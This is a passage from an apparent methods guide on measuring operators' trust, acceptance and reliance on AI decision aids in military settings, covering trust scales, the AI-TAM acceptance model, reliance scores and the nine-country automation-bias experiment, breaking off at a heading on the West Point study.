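Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, based on how strongly the answers rise and fall together. It usually falls between 0 and 1. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha of at least 0.7 for a new scale and 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95 for either, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat one another. Adding items raises alpha even if the new items are no better than the old ones.

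Alpha is calculated from a particular set of answers, so the same scale can have different alphas in different groups. The eight-item trust scale in the drone experiment had an alpha of 0.94 among military participants and 0.74 among civilians. Three items about the need for decisiveness had an alpha of 0.08 in the military group, and Kox and colleagues dropped them from the analysis.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of questionnaire items whose answers vary together, which may indicate that each group measures a separate quality. It needs far more respondents than most units can supply, so an evaluator with 20 operators will have to rely on other people's validation studies.

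### The 2025 validation of the long and short forms

McGrath and colleagues ran four online studies with people in the United States. In the first two, with 270 people each, participants read a short story about their past experience with an AI system, then filled in the 12-item scale. The systems were a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommended phone plans, and an app for either medical diagnosis or flight bookings. The system had performed well or badly in the first study, and had acted fairly or unfairly in the second. For example, the unfair virtual assistant listed sponsored phone plans first without saying they were sponsored.

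Participants trusted the better system more in every comparison, by 1.6 to 2.3 points. Alpha was 0.94 in both studies. The negative items formed one group and the positive items another. The item about being wary fitted both groups at first, but fitted better with the negative items in the second study.

The researchers also asked participants whether they would follow the system's recommendation, a measure of behavioural intention. Age, education, gender, propensity to trust and the version of the story together explained between 32% and 64% of the variation in intention. Adding the trust score raised this to between 70% and 88%, and trust was the strongest predictor for every system.

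The third study (182 people) and the fourth (180 people) compared the two forms using only the phone-plan assistant. Each participant filled in one form.

| What the story varied | Form | Average trust, worse assistant | Average trust, better assistant | Alpha | Variation in intention explained, all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 0.97 | 85% |
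| Fairness | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Fairness | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 0.97 | 88% |

The short form predicted intention at least as well as the long one, even when the story was about fairness, which none of the short form's three items mentions. But scores on the two forms are not interchangeable. The badly performing assistant scored 3.45 on the long form and 2.66 on the short one, perhaps because people can think a system is useless without calling it deceptive. An evaluator who switched from the long form to the short one halfway through a trial could mistake this difference for a loss of trust.

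The short form's alpha of 0.97 means that its three items correlate at about 0.92 on average, so respondents were in effect answering nearly the same question three times. Twelve items need an average correlation of only about 0.57 to reach an alpha of 0.94. The short form is acceptable for tracking changes in overall trust, but it can't show why trust changed.

The scale's predictions of intention also need some caution, because the intention item "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close in meaning to the trust item "I can trust the AI assistant", and participants answered both within minutes of each other. McGrath and colleagues had chosen the three trust items partly because they correlated strongly with intention, although they then tested the items on new participants. No participant in the four studies used a real system or had anything to lose, and the researchers call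 for tests against actual behaviour. The results support using the scale to compare attitudes, but they do not show how operators will act with a real system.

### Whether distrust is a separate quality

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust because people's ratings of words for the two had correlations of about −0.95. But those ratings were about what the words mean. Even if the words are opposites, a soldier can trust a tool in some respects and distrust it in others.

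The evidence closest to military use comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined six of the laboratory's studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. Of 604 completed forms, they kept 503, from 91 people. The five negative items again formed one group and the seven positive items another. People who trusted the agent more tended to distrust it less, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two groups of items once the negative ones were reversed. Using only one form per person gave the same two groups and a correlation of 0.69.

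The researchers discarded forms that gave the same answer to at least three of the negative items and four of the positive ones, because they considered such answers contradictory. This rule would catch careless respondents, but also anyone who both trusted and distrusted the agent. Removing those people should make trust and distrust look more like opposites, yet the items still formed two groups.

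Separate scores for trust and distrust were less helpful when Wright and colleagues reanalysed a threat-classification experiment with 20 participants. The total score was significantly lower when participants had to complete the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent showed what it had learned from their input. Scored separately, trust was lower (4.50 versus 5.16) and distrust was higher (2.55 versus 2.14), but neither difference was significant, although the one for trust came close. Trust was related to how reliable participants thought the agent was in all four conditions, but distrust was in only one. That could mean that distrust reflects something other than perceived reliability, but with 20 participants a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance.

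A larger study, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. In it, 1,485 people watched videos of good and bad chatbots and automated vehicles. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. A model that treated them as two separate qualities fitted the answers clearly better than a model that treated them as one, although it did not meet one of the researchers' own standards for a good fit. The researchers advise against reversing the negative items or calculating a total score.

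The wording of the scale makes all of these results hard to interpret. Every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive, so the items would also split into two groups if people just responded differently to negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both acknowledge this. A better test would include negative statements about trust, such as "The system is unreliable", and positive statements about the absence of distrust, such as "The system shows me its mistakes". If the answers still grouped by wording, the second quality would probably be an artefact of that wording.

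McGrath and colleagues accept a total score because alpha for all 12 items is high. This is a weak argument because using alpha presupposes that the items measure a single quality, so a high value can't show that they do. Until someone establishes whether trust and distrust are one quality or two, evaluators should report them separately and add the total only for comparison with older studies. The short form has no negative items, so it can't provide a distrust score.

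### How trust questionnaires fail

Some questionnaire items give higher scores for blind faith in the system. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire includes "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct". An operator should disagree if only 32% of the detector's alerts are correct. Another item measures whether users believe the system rather than themselves when they are uncertain. They often should if the system is right 90% of the time and they are right 70% of the time. Whether a high faith score is good therefore depends on the system, and averaging it into a total where higher counts as better favors the most credulous operators.

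Other items do not fit military tasks. A targeting tool that works as intended may well have "a harmful or injurious outcome", so an analyst could agree with that item because she trusts the tool. "The system provides security" could refer to protecting against attack or protecting data. The familiarity item is a problem in any setting, because a person can be very familiar with a bad system. It was the weakest of the 12 items in the Army data, and Wright and colleagues suggest rewording or removing it.

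Scharowski and colleagues warn that any change to an existing trust questionnaire can affect what it measures, and they cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify one. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) makes the same point about Jian's scale. Replacing "the system" with the tool's name is fairly safe, but an evaluator who rewrites the item about harm as "The tool will cause harm to people it should not" should try it on a few operators first, ask them what they think it means, and report the change. Building a new scale for one task takes much more work. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes six stages of development and testing for a scale that covers only AI medical support.

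Filling in a form also interrupts the work. An operator who stops to rate her trust during a simulated attack loses track of the screen, and the questions may prompt her to think about the tool's faults. It is better to ask between trials and to keep repeated measurements short. A few trust items can also go into a longer survey, as with the five in AI-TAM, a framework by Ilaria Baroni and colleagues for studying acceptance of AI. Tired respondents may tick the same answer all the way down. This is easy to spot on the 12-item scale, where someone who ticks 6 throughout has called the system both deceptive and dependable, but the three-item form doesn't allow this check.

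Rank can influence the answers too. If a colonel has spent a year arguing for the tool, a corporal may not want to call it unreliable on a form the colonel will read. Someone from outside the unit should collect the forms and give commanders only group results. In a crew of five, rank and hours at the console are enough to identify a person even with names removed. The evaluator should also not announce that the unit hopes to see trust rise.

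Even when the items are well chosen and the answers honest, a trust score is hard to compare with a tool's hit rate, because no table converts a score of 5.0 into the hit rate that would justify it. The evaluator can add a question from Jennifer Ross's questionnaire that asks what percentage of the system's responses the user thinks were correct. Suppose the analyst says 85% for the desert and 80% for towns. The tool's actual hit rates are 90% and 50%, so she slightly underestimates it in the desert and overestimates it by 30 percentage points in towns. The evaluator can compare her estimate directly with test results, but it is a belief about the tool's accuracy and does not replace the trust score.

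## The AI-TAM framework of Baroni and colleagues

A trust score does not show whether people will use a system, which armed forces usually also want to know before they buy or field a decision aid. Researchers have built acceptance models to predict use. In 2022, Ilaria Baroni and colleagues published AI-TAM, which adds trust and two other constructs to the best known of these models, the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM).

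### The Technology Acceptance Model

Fred Davis proposed TAM in 1989 to explain why people accept computer technology. *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis* defines the model's two main predictors as beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a technology will improve one's performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will be free of effort.

Both beliefs influence a person's attitude towards using the technology, and that attitude influences behavioural intention, which is the person's stated intention to use it. Ease of use also has an indirect effect because it influences how useful the person finds the technology, as *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* explains. If an imagery tool takes two minutes to load each picture, an analyst gets through fewer pictures and will probably find the tool less useful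 as well as more annoying.

Azzini, Baroni and Celino (2025), in *Assessing human factors in AI adoption by employees*, list a version of the TAM items that an evaluator can use for almost any tool. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Six items cover usefulness: whether the tool would speed up tasks, improve performance, raise productivity, increase effectiveness, make the job easier and be useful overall. Six more cover ease of use, including how easily the respondent could learn to operate the tool and become skilful with it. Two of these six are nearly duplicates, because both are about whether the tool is "clear and understandable". Behavioural intention has only one item, "I think I would use this tool regularly at work", and this version has none for attitude.

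That last item assumes that people can choose whether to use the tool. A corporal whose commander has ordered the section to use it will do so regularly whatever he thinks of it, so his agreement may only show that he intends to follow orders. Later models partly account for such pressure. An extended TAM includes the subjective norm, which covers pressure from peers and supervisors, and the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) includes social influence.

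### What AI-TAM adds

TAM dates from when software mostly stored, calculated and displayed information. An AI system can run as designed and still give a wrong answer, and its developers may expect users to find and correct these errors. In *AI-TAM* (2022), Baroni and colleagues asked how AI features, the quality of the AI's results and this extra work affect acceptance.

Baroni and colleagues added three constructs to the model. Two of them, trust in AI and perceived quality of AI output, come from research on explainable AI, which develops ways to make an AI system's decisions understandable to its users. The third, collaborative intention, is a user's stated willingness to put effort into the AI process, for instance by checking or correcting the AI's output.

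| Construct | What a high score means | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | The tool would improve my work | From TAM; raises intention |
| Perceived ease of use | The tool would take little effort | From TAM; raises usefulness and intention |
| Trust in AI | I expect the AI to help me | Added; raises intention, usefulness and ease of use |
| Perceived quality of AI output | The AI's results look good to me | Added; raises intention, usefulness and ease of use |
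| Behavioural intention | I would use the tool | From TAM; linked to collaborative intention |
| Collaborative intention | I would put work into the AI process | Added; linked to behavioural intention |

Trust and perceived quality are easy to confuse. An analyst may think most of the imagery tool's flags are right and still not trust it to warn her of a launcher in time, because she has seen it miss one. Perceived quality is also only an impression, separate from the tool's measured hit rate, which AI-TAM does not include.

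Trust might make a tool easier to use because an analyst who trusts the flags redoes less of the work herself, so the job feels lighter. The influence could also run the other way, with an easy-to-use display making people trust the classifier behind it.

In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), Choung and colleagues also added trust to TAM and argued for measuring its dimensions separately. They suggest, for example, that making an AI seem human might raise human-like trust without changing people's opinion of how well it works. A staff testing a planning aid with a chat window could run into this problem, since officers may come to like its manner without learning anything about its plans. *Factors Affecting Human-Generated AI Collaboration*, which deals with people's intention to collaborate with generative AI, calls for a concept of trust that covers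 both the AI's process and its results.

Collaborative intention, AI-TAM's most distinctive addition, belongs to human-in-the-loop design, in which people supply data, validate results or take part in decisions. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes an example from air traffic management, where controllers and pilots did not fully trust automated suggestions for keeping aircraft apart. Researchers increased acceptance by combining a learning algorithm with solutions that people had produced.

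That kind of contribution may make the aid a weaker second opinion. An aid that learns from its users' solutions will tend to match their judgments more often, and they will probably like it better for that, but it may also pick up their mistakes. Corrections based on what an object later turned out to be don't carry this risk, so a unit should prefer them where it can get them.

### The test with a car insurance app

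Baroni and colleagues tested AI-TAM with BumpOut, an app that lets insurance customers report car damage and uses AI to estimate it. The study used two interactive prototypes of the app. Participants recruited through a crowdsourcing campaign used them to report a given accident from start to finish.

Trust and perceived output quality had strong positive effects on behavioural intention, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Behavioural intention was strongly linked to collaborative intention. Baroni and colleagues concluded that developers can successfully ask ordinary app users to help with the AI's work.

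Acceptance researchers often estimate such links with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that fits all the links in a model at once, and give each link a path coefficient. Suppose the standardised coefficient from trust to intention is 0.3. Among people who are alike on the other predictors, those whose trust is one standard deviation higher would then tend to have an intention 0.3 standard deviations higher. To find an indirect effect, one multiplies the coefficients along the route. If trust also had a coefficient of 0.5 on usefulness, and usefulness one of 0.4 on intention, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the total effect of trust 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. (These coefficients are invented and are not results for BumpOut.)

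A large coefficient does not prove that trust causes intention. When people rate everything on one form after one session, those who enjoyed the session may give high ratings throughout. To separate cause from general goodwill, a researcher has to vary something, such as the AI's accuracy, and see which ratings change.

AI mistakes are also easier to catch and correct in car insurance than in much military work. A customer has time to compare the AI's estimate with the damage to the car and can dispute the result. An imagery analyst may never learn whether the object she flagged was a launcher. Her superiors may be pressing for an answer, and a mistake may harm people she doesn't know. The BumpOut results therefore make it plausible that trust and perceived quality also matter to military users, but they can't show how much.

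The link between the two intentions deserves particular caution because participants only said that they would contribute effort, which is easier than contributing it. Spending ten seconds once a year correcting an estimate is also much less work than correcting two hundred flags a night.

### The 2025 composite questionnaire

Baroni and Celino returned to the subject with Antonia Azzini in 2025. They wanted one form that would cover the effects of AI on employees, reflect the European Union's AI Act and its guidelines for trustworthy AI, and take only a few minutes. They took items from seven existing scales:

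| Scale | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | 6 | Mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort, success and frustration |
| TAM | 13 | Usefulness, ease of use and intention |
| System Usability Scale | 10 | How simple and consistent the system is to use |
| Trust items from an explainable-AI scale | 5 | Trust in the tool |
| Job-replacement items from the AI Anxiety Scale | 5 | Fear of replacement and dependence |
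| Self-efficacy in AI learning | 4 | Confidence in learning to use AI at work |
| Career achievement | 6 | Whether one's own skills and work still matter |

That makes 49 items. The form leaves out perceived output quality and collaborative intention, so it is not a revised AI-TAM. An evaluator who wants to know whether operators will check the AI's output has to add items about that.

The five trust items need some work before they go to soldiers:

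| Trust item, in short | Scoring | Difficulty on a military form |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the tool, which works well | As answered | Makes two statements at once |
| Relying on it will bring the right answers | As answered | Does not specify the task |
| Tends not to trust the tool | Reversed | Lowers the score of trusting users if nobody reverses it |
| Does better than a novice | As answered | A test could settle it |
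| Very reliable, and correct all the time | As answered | Gives the most credulous user the highest mark |

Azzini and colleagues scored trust as the average of these five items, but they do not say whether they reversed the negative item first. If the average answer to that item was 3, the reversed score would be 5, so leaving it unreversed would lower the trust average by 0.4 points.

The pilot was part of PERKS, a European research project on industrial know-how. *Eliciting and Exploiting Procedural Knowledge in Industry 5.0*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes the three sites. At the appliance maker Beko Europe, an AI assistant guided workers through shutting down machinery safely before maintenance. At Fagor Automation, a chatbot gave junior technicians access to experts' knowledge about setting up machine tools. At Siemens, another chatbot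 explained the rules for distributing energy in a small power grid.

Thirteen employees did tasks with this help that they normally did without it, then filled in the form in 7 minutes on average, or about 9 seconds per item. These were their average scores:

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Career achievement | 83% |
| Self-efficacy in AI learning | 77% |
| Behavioural intention | 67% |
| Perceived ease of use | 67% |
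| Perceived usefulness | 66% |
| System usability | 60% |
| Fear of replacement | 59% |
| Trust in AI | 55% |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 39% |

Azzini and colleagues call the trust score low to medium and conclude that these workplaces are still far from fully accepting AI. They do not claim to have validated the questionnaire statistically, and 13 participants would have been too few to do so. One participant moving from the lowest possible score to the highest would have shifted the group's average by nearly 8 percentage points.

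The percentages are also hard to interpret because Azzini and colleagues don't explain how they converted averages on a scale from 1 to 7. If they divided by 7, a trust score of 55% means an average answer of about 3.9, just below the midpoint of 4. If they treated 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, it means an average of 4.3, just above the midpoint. A unit that uses the form should report the original averages.

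The label "fear of replacement" is slightly misleading, because three of the scale's five items are about becoming dependent on AI or lazy, and one of those also mentions losing reasoning skills. Those three items could interest a military evaluator more than the two about replacement. An analyst who worries about growing dependent on an imagery tool may well be the one who keeps opening the original images, so a high score on those three items is not in itself a reason to reassure her. The two items about replacement measure a different worry and need a separate average.

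### Adapting AI-TAM to a military aid

No armed force appears to have published a study that uses AI-TAM, so an evaluator has to adapt it from this civilian work. The best starting point is the decision the results should inform. If a commander wants to know whether analysts would choose the tool, the intention item has to make clear that they are free to refuse it. If use is compulsory, it makes more sense to drop that item and focus on what analysts would do with the output.

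The evaluator then writes items for one task at a time. The following examples are unvalidated illustrations. Respondents would rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Construct | Illustrative item for an imagery tool | Illustrative item for a planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | "With this tool I would find launchers in towns sooner" | "With this tool we would compare more courses of action before the deadline" |
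| Perceived ease of use | "I could get from a flag to the original image quickly" | "I could change an assumption in the plan without help" |
| Perceived quality of AI output | "The tool's flags in towns are usually right" | "The routes it proposes are usually passable for our vehicles" |
| Trust in AI | "I am confident that the tool will help me find launchers in towns before they fire" | "I am confident that the tool will help us avoid plans that fail" |
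| Behavioural intention | "If the choice were mine, I would use the tool for towns" | "If the choice were mine, I would use the tool for first drafts" |
| Collaborative intention: correcting | "I would mark wrong flags so that the developers can fix them" | "I would record why we rejected a proposal" |
| Collaborative intention: checking | "I would open the original image before forwarding a flag, even with a long queue" | "I would verify the supply figures before briefing the commander" |

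The table splits collaborative intention into correcting and checking because corrections improve later versions of the tool, while checks can stop an immediate mistake. An analyst short of time might do one and skip the other, and a single average would not show the difference. Each part needs several items, as do the other constructs.

Some constructs that AI-TAM lacks may be worth adding. *The collaboration code* points out that someone can find an AI tool very useful and still reject it over privacy risks or ethical concerns, which TAM does not cover. A legal adviser could easily take that view of a targeting aid. Without an item such as "I could justify using this tool under our rules of engagement" (again, only an illustration), the evaluator might mistake a legal objection for a dislike of the technology and recommend more training.

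A few operators should try the new items before the main survey. If their interpretations of "usually right" range from 60% to 99%, the evaluator can ask for a percentage instead. Respondents should already have used the tool on realistic cases, including some that it gets wrong.

The evaluator reverse-scores any negative items, then averages the items for each construct separately. The evaluator does not add the constructs together, because the total could rise if the tool became easier to use, even while its output got worse.

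Few units have enough operators to estimate the paths between constructs. *Beyond Adoption Intention* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a study of business software, gives two ways to set a minimum sample size for one common type of structural equation model. A rule of thumb requires ten respondents for every path that leads into the construct with the most incoming paths. If usefulness, ease of use, trust and perceived quality all lead to intention, that means at least 40 people. A stricter calculation put the minimum for that study at about 146. A section of 20 analysts can still compare its averages for two tasks, or before and after training, but it should not publish a path diagram.

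### Estonian officers and ground robots

Saremat (2024), in *An Analysis of Factors That Impact the Will of Officers and Cadets*, used the simpler TAM to survey officers and cadets in Estonia about their willingness to use unmanned ground robots. Saremat invited all 702 people in the target group, who served in the Land Forces, the General Staff and the Estonian Military Academy, and 344 answered the online questionnaire.

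Perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, trust in technology and age together explained 48% of the variation in willingness. Perceived risk also played a part in the link between ease of use and willingness. Saremat concluded that TAM is suitable for studying these robots.

The four factors explain 48% of the variance in willingness, which is respectable for a survey of attitudes but leaves a lot of room for error about individuals. The typical error in predicting one officer's willingness would still be 72% as large as if one guessed the group's average for everybody (the square root of 1 − 0.48). The model can help a headquarters decide whether to work on usefulness or on ease of use, but it is a poor basis for choosing which lieutenant should get a robot.

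Half of the target group did not reply, and officers interested in robots may have been more likely to reply. The survey measured dispositional trust, people's general tendency to trust technology, whereas AI-TAM measures trust in a particular AI.

Saying that one would use a decision aid is also less specific than saying that one would use a ground robot. An officer who says he would use a robot to carry ammunition has more or less described what will happen, but an analyst who says she would use an imagery tool might mean that she would glance at its flags after her own search, or that she would forward them without reading them.

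### When high acceptance is a warning

The main objection to acceptance models for AI follows from that ambiguity. Pham and colleagues agree that TAM predicts intentions well, but argue that it "asks the wrong question in AI-enabled contexts". People can intend to use a system and still make bad decisions, because they accept its conclusions uncritically or keep discounting good ones.

This could mislead a commander. For example, two hypothetical units use the same imagery tool. As before, the tool's flags are right 90% of the time in the desert and 50% in towns. All scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

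| Measure | Unit A, desert | Unit A, towns | Unit B, desert | Unit B, towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality of AI output | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Trust in AI | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Behavioural intention | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Willingness to check | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

Unit A scores higher on acceptance, with an average intention of about 6 against 4.6 in Unit B. But its analysts have hardly noticed that the tool is much worse in towns, and they plan to check slightly less there. Unit B's analysts trust the tool where it works and intend to check it where it doesn't. A programme office that rewards high intention would send trainers to Unit B, though Unit A needs them more.

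Path coefficients would not reveal the problem either. If a slick demonstration raised everyone's trust by one point, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would every correlation and coefficient. A model can therefore fit the data well even in a unit where everyone trusts the tool too much.

The trust item about being able to count on the tool "to be correct all the time" further distorts the trust score. Imagine two analysts who both score 6 on each of the other four trust items, after reverse-scoring. One knows that the tool sometimes fails and answers 1 on this item, so her trust score is 5.0. The other answers 7 and scores 6.2. No fielded classifier is always correct, so the whole difference comes from a false belief. The evaluator should remove the item from the trust score but could keep it as a separate warning sign, because anyone who agrees with it needs to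 see the tool fail in training.

Pham and colleagues tried to get closer to outcomes by adding decision quality to their model. They surveyed 250 business professionals in Vietnam who used analytical software but had no technical background. Respondents who trusted the software more also rated their own decisions as better. But people who trust a bad system too much would also believe that it helps them decide well, so we would expect this result whether or not the trust was justified.

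Others doubt that adding constructs to TAM is enough. *Why Artificial Intelligence Challenges the Foundations of Technology Acceptance Models* reviewed 12,048 publications from 1985 to 2025, of which 155 dealt with the acceptance of AI. TAM and UTAUT still accounted for nearly 70% of studies, but newer work gives more weight to trust, ethics and the organisation around the user. The review leaves open whether these factors can be added to an existing model or require a new one. For anyone about to run a survey, that question matters less than the lack of a comparison with the tool's actual performance, which a new theory of acceptance would not automatically provide.

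AI-TAM has one advantage over TAM here. TAM counts effort only against a system. An imagery tool that makes analysts open the original picture before forwarding a flag would score worse on ease of use than one that lets them forward it with a click, although the first may prevent more wrong strikes. AI-TAM measures collaborative intention, so an evaluator can record whether users accept such work as part of the job. If a unit's intention to use the tool is high but its willingness to check is low, the evaluator has a reason to look for automation bias that a TAM survey would not have provided.

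The BumpOut result shows that the measure still has a weakness. People who wanted to use that app were also the ones willing to contribute to it. Enthusiasm may be a good motive for sending corrections to a developer, but the best motive for checking a flag is doubting it. An analyst who likes the tool may promise to send corrections and check flags, then check very little because she sees no need.

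*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether the "rationalistic approaches" that defence organisations often use to adopt AI are appropriate, and recommends studying adoption in the workplace where people use the AI. Collaborative intention is suited to such a study because the tool can log how often analysts open the original image before forwarding a flag, separately for desert and town images. The evaluator can then compare a month of those records with what the same analysts said they would do.

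## Measuring what users do with the AI's advice

A log of which images an analyst opened shows that she checked the tool's flags, but not whether the tool changed her mind. If she and the tool both call an object a launcher, she may have followed the tool or reached the same answer herself. To tell the difference, the evaluator has to know what she thought before she saw the tool's answer.

### First answer, advice, final answer

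In the usual procedure, the user judges a case alone, receives advice that the evaluator knows to be right or wrong, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the procedure to research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. Studies that put an AI in the advisor's place became common around 2020.

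*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty of them used this sequence. Twenty also relied on novices, so there is little evidence about trained specialists. Researchers have not agreed on how to score the results.

Asking operators for an answer before they see the tool's label changes the task. At a real console, the label is often on the screen when the operator first looks, and she may adopt it without forming her own view. Having to answer first prevents this, and may also make her look harder than usual or defend her first answer afterwards. The procedure therefore probably understates automation bias for a system that shows its label straight away. An evaluator can check this by giving a second, randomly chosen group the same images with the label already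 showing and comparing how often each group's final answers match the tool's wrong ones.

### The switching rate and the two reliance scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

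Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that do:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's own errors that she corrected after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her own right answers that she kept against wrong advice.

In a hypothetical example, two analysts each label the same 100 images as launcher or truck. The evaluator chose the images so that the AI tool is right on only 60 of them, which gives enough wrong advice to study. Before seeing the tool's advice, each analyst labels 70 images correctly.

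| First answer | Tool's advice | Final answer | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 42 | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 21 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 12 |

The measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 73/100 = 73% | 73/100 = 73% |
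| Switching rate | 19/46 = 41% | 19/46 = 41% |
| Own errors corrected | 12/18 = 67% | 5/18 = 28% |
| Own right answers kept | 21/28 = 75% | 14/28 = 50% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 61% |

Analysts A and B agree with the tool equally often and switch their answers equally often. But the tool's advice raises A's accuracy from 70% to 75% and lowers B's to 61%, and only the two reliance scores account for this difference.

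The scores leave out the 54 images on which the analyst and the tool agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when the AI gives the same answer as the person, nobody can tell whether she is relying on the AI or on herself. They also exclude cases in which someone abandons an answer that matches the AI's.

The two scores are most informative together, because a user who never switches keeps 100% of her right answers but corrects none of her errors, and one who always switches does the reverse. If a user switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the scores add up to 100%. Analyst A's add up to 142%, so she could often tell good advice from bad. Analyst B's add up to 78%, so he switched more often when the advice was wrong. This could happen if the decoys that fool the tool also look convincing to him once the tool has pointed them out.

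This sum, which Schemmer and colleagues do not use as a measure, changes the interpretation of their own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 29.6% of their errors and kept 71.9% of their right answers. These scores add up to about 101%, because participants switched in 30% of cases when the opposing advice was right and in 28% when it was wrong. They could hardly tell right advice from wrong and were simply reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

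Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. They corrected 38.9% of their errors and kept 69.5% of their right answers, and these two rates add up to 108%. The gain in corrected errors was only just statistically significant.

### Reading the scores

Keeping a low share of right answers against wrong advice does not by itself prove automation bias. An analyst might follow the imagery tool whenever its answer about a desert image differs from hers. She then keeps none of her right answers on these images when the tool is wrong, but she can do no better if she cannot recognise its errors. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors without a recognisable pattern.

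*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with a benchmark, the accuracy they would reach by combining their own first judgement and the AI's recommendation in the best possible way. It also compares them with a baseline, the accuracy of using only the person's judgement or only the AI's recommendation. An analyst who falls below the baseline would have done better to rely on only one of the two.

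An accurate tool makes the test harder to run because it produces few cases in which the tool is wrong and the analyst is right. In 100 desert images, there would be only about 7 such cases if the tool's errors were independent of the analyst's, so one different decision would move the second score by 14 percentage points. Pooling 20 analysts gives about 140 cases, which is enough to describe the group but not individual analysts. The evaluator can instead pick more images on which the tool fails, but attentive analysts will notice the extra errors and trust the tool less than they would in normal use. Evaluators who do this should publish the tool's accuracy in the test next to the scores.

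Both scores also treat all errors alike. Switching from a correct "truck" to the AI's incorrect "launcher" could lead to a strike on civilians, while the opposite error means a missed target. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the evaluator needs to count the two types of error separately.

Studies also use different labels for the same behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes for naming the outcomes. A person who drops a wrong answer for right advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The denominators used to calculate rates vary too. Analyst A gave up 7 of the 28 right answers that the tool contradicted, which is an over-reliance rate of 25%. If over-reliance means ending up with any wrong answer that the tool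 gave, the 12 images on which she and the tool were both wrong also count, and her rate becomes 19 out of 40, or 48%. A published percentage is hard to use without the counts behind it, as the best-known military experiment shows.

### The nine-country experiment

The West Point experiment repeats one that two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, had already run with the general public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. *International Studies Quarterly* published it in 2024.

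Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more. The last five of these were harder than the first five. Some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer.

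Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong and there were only two possible labels, so the advice would contradict half of all first answers regardless of the participants' skill. If nearly all the changes came after a contradiction, participants changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements. The switching rate therefore depends on whether it is calculated over all trials with advice or only over disagreements.

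The main finding was that the chance of switching after AI advice first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other characteristics held equal, the predicted chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at its peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners avoid the AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed are more balanced.

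The curve fits that account but does not establish it, because it includes switches to both right and wrong advice. The people who switched least may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. A separate analysis in the appendix gives better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant switches by those with the least AI background were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

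Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is sensible, since someone who is guessing has less to lose by taking advice.

### The West Point experiment

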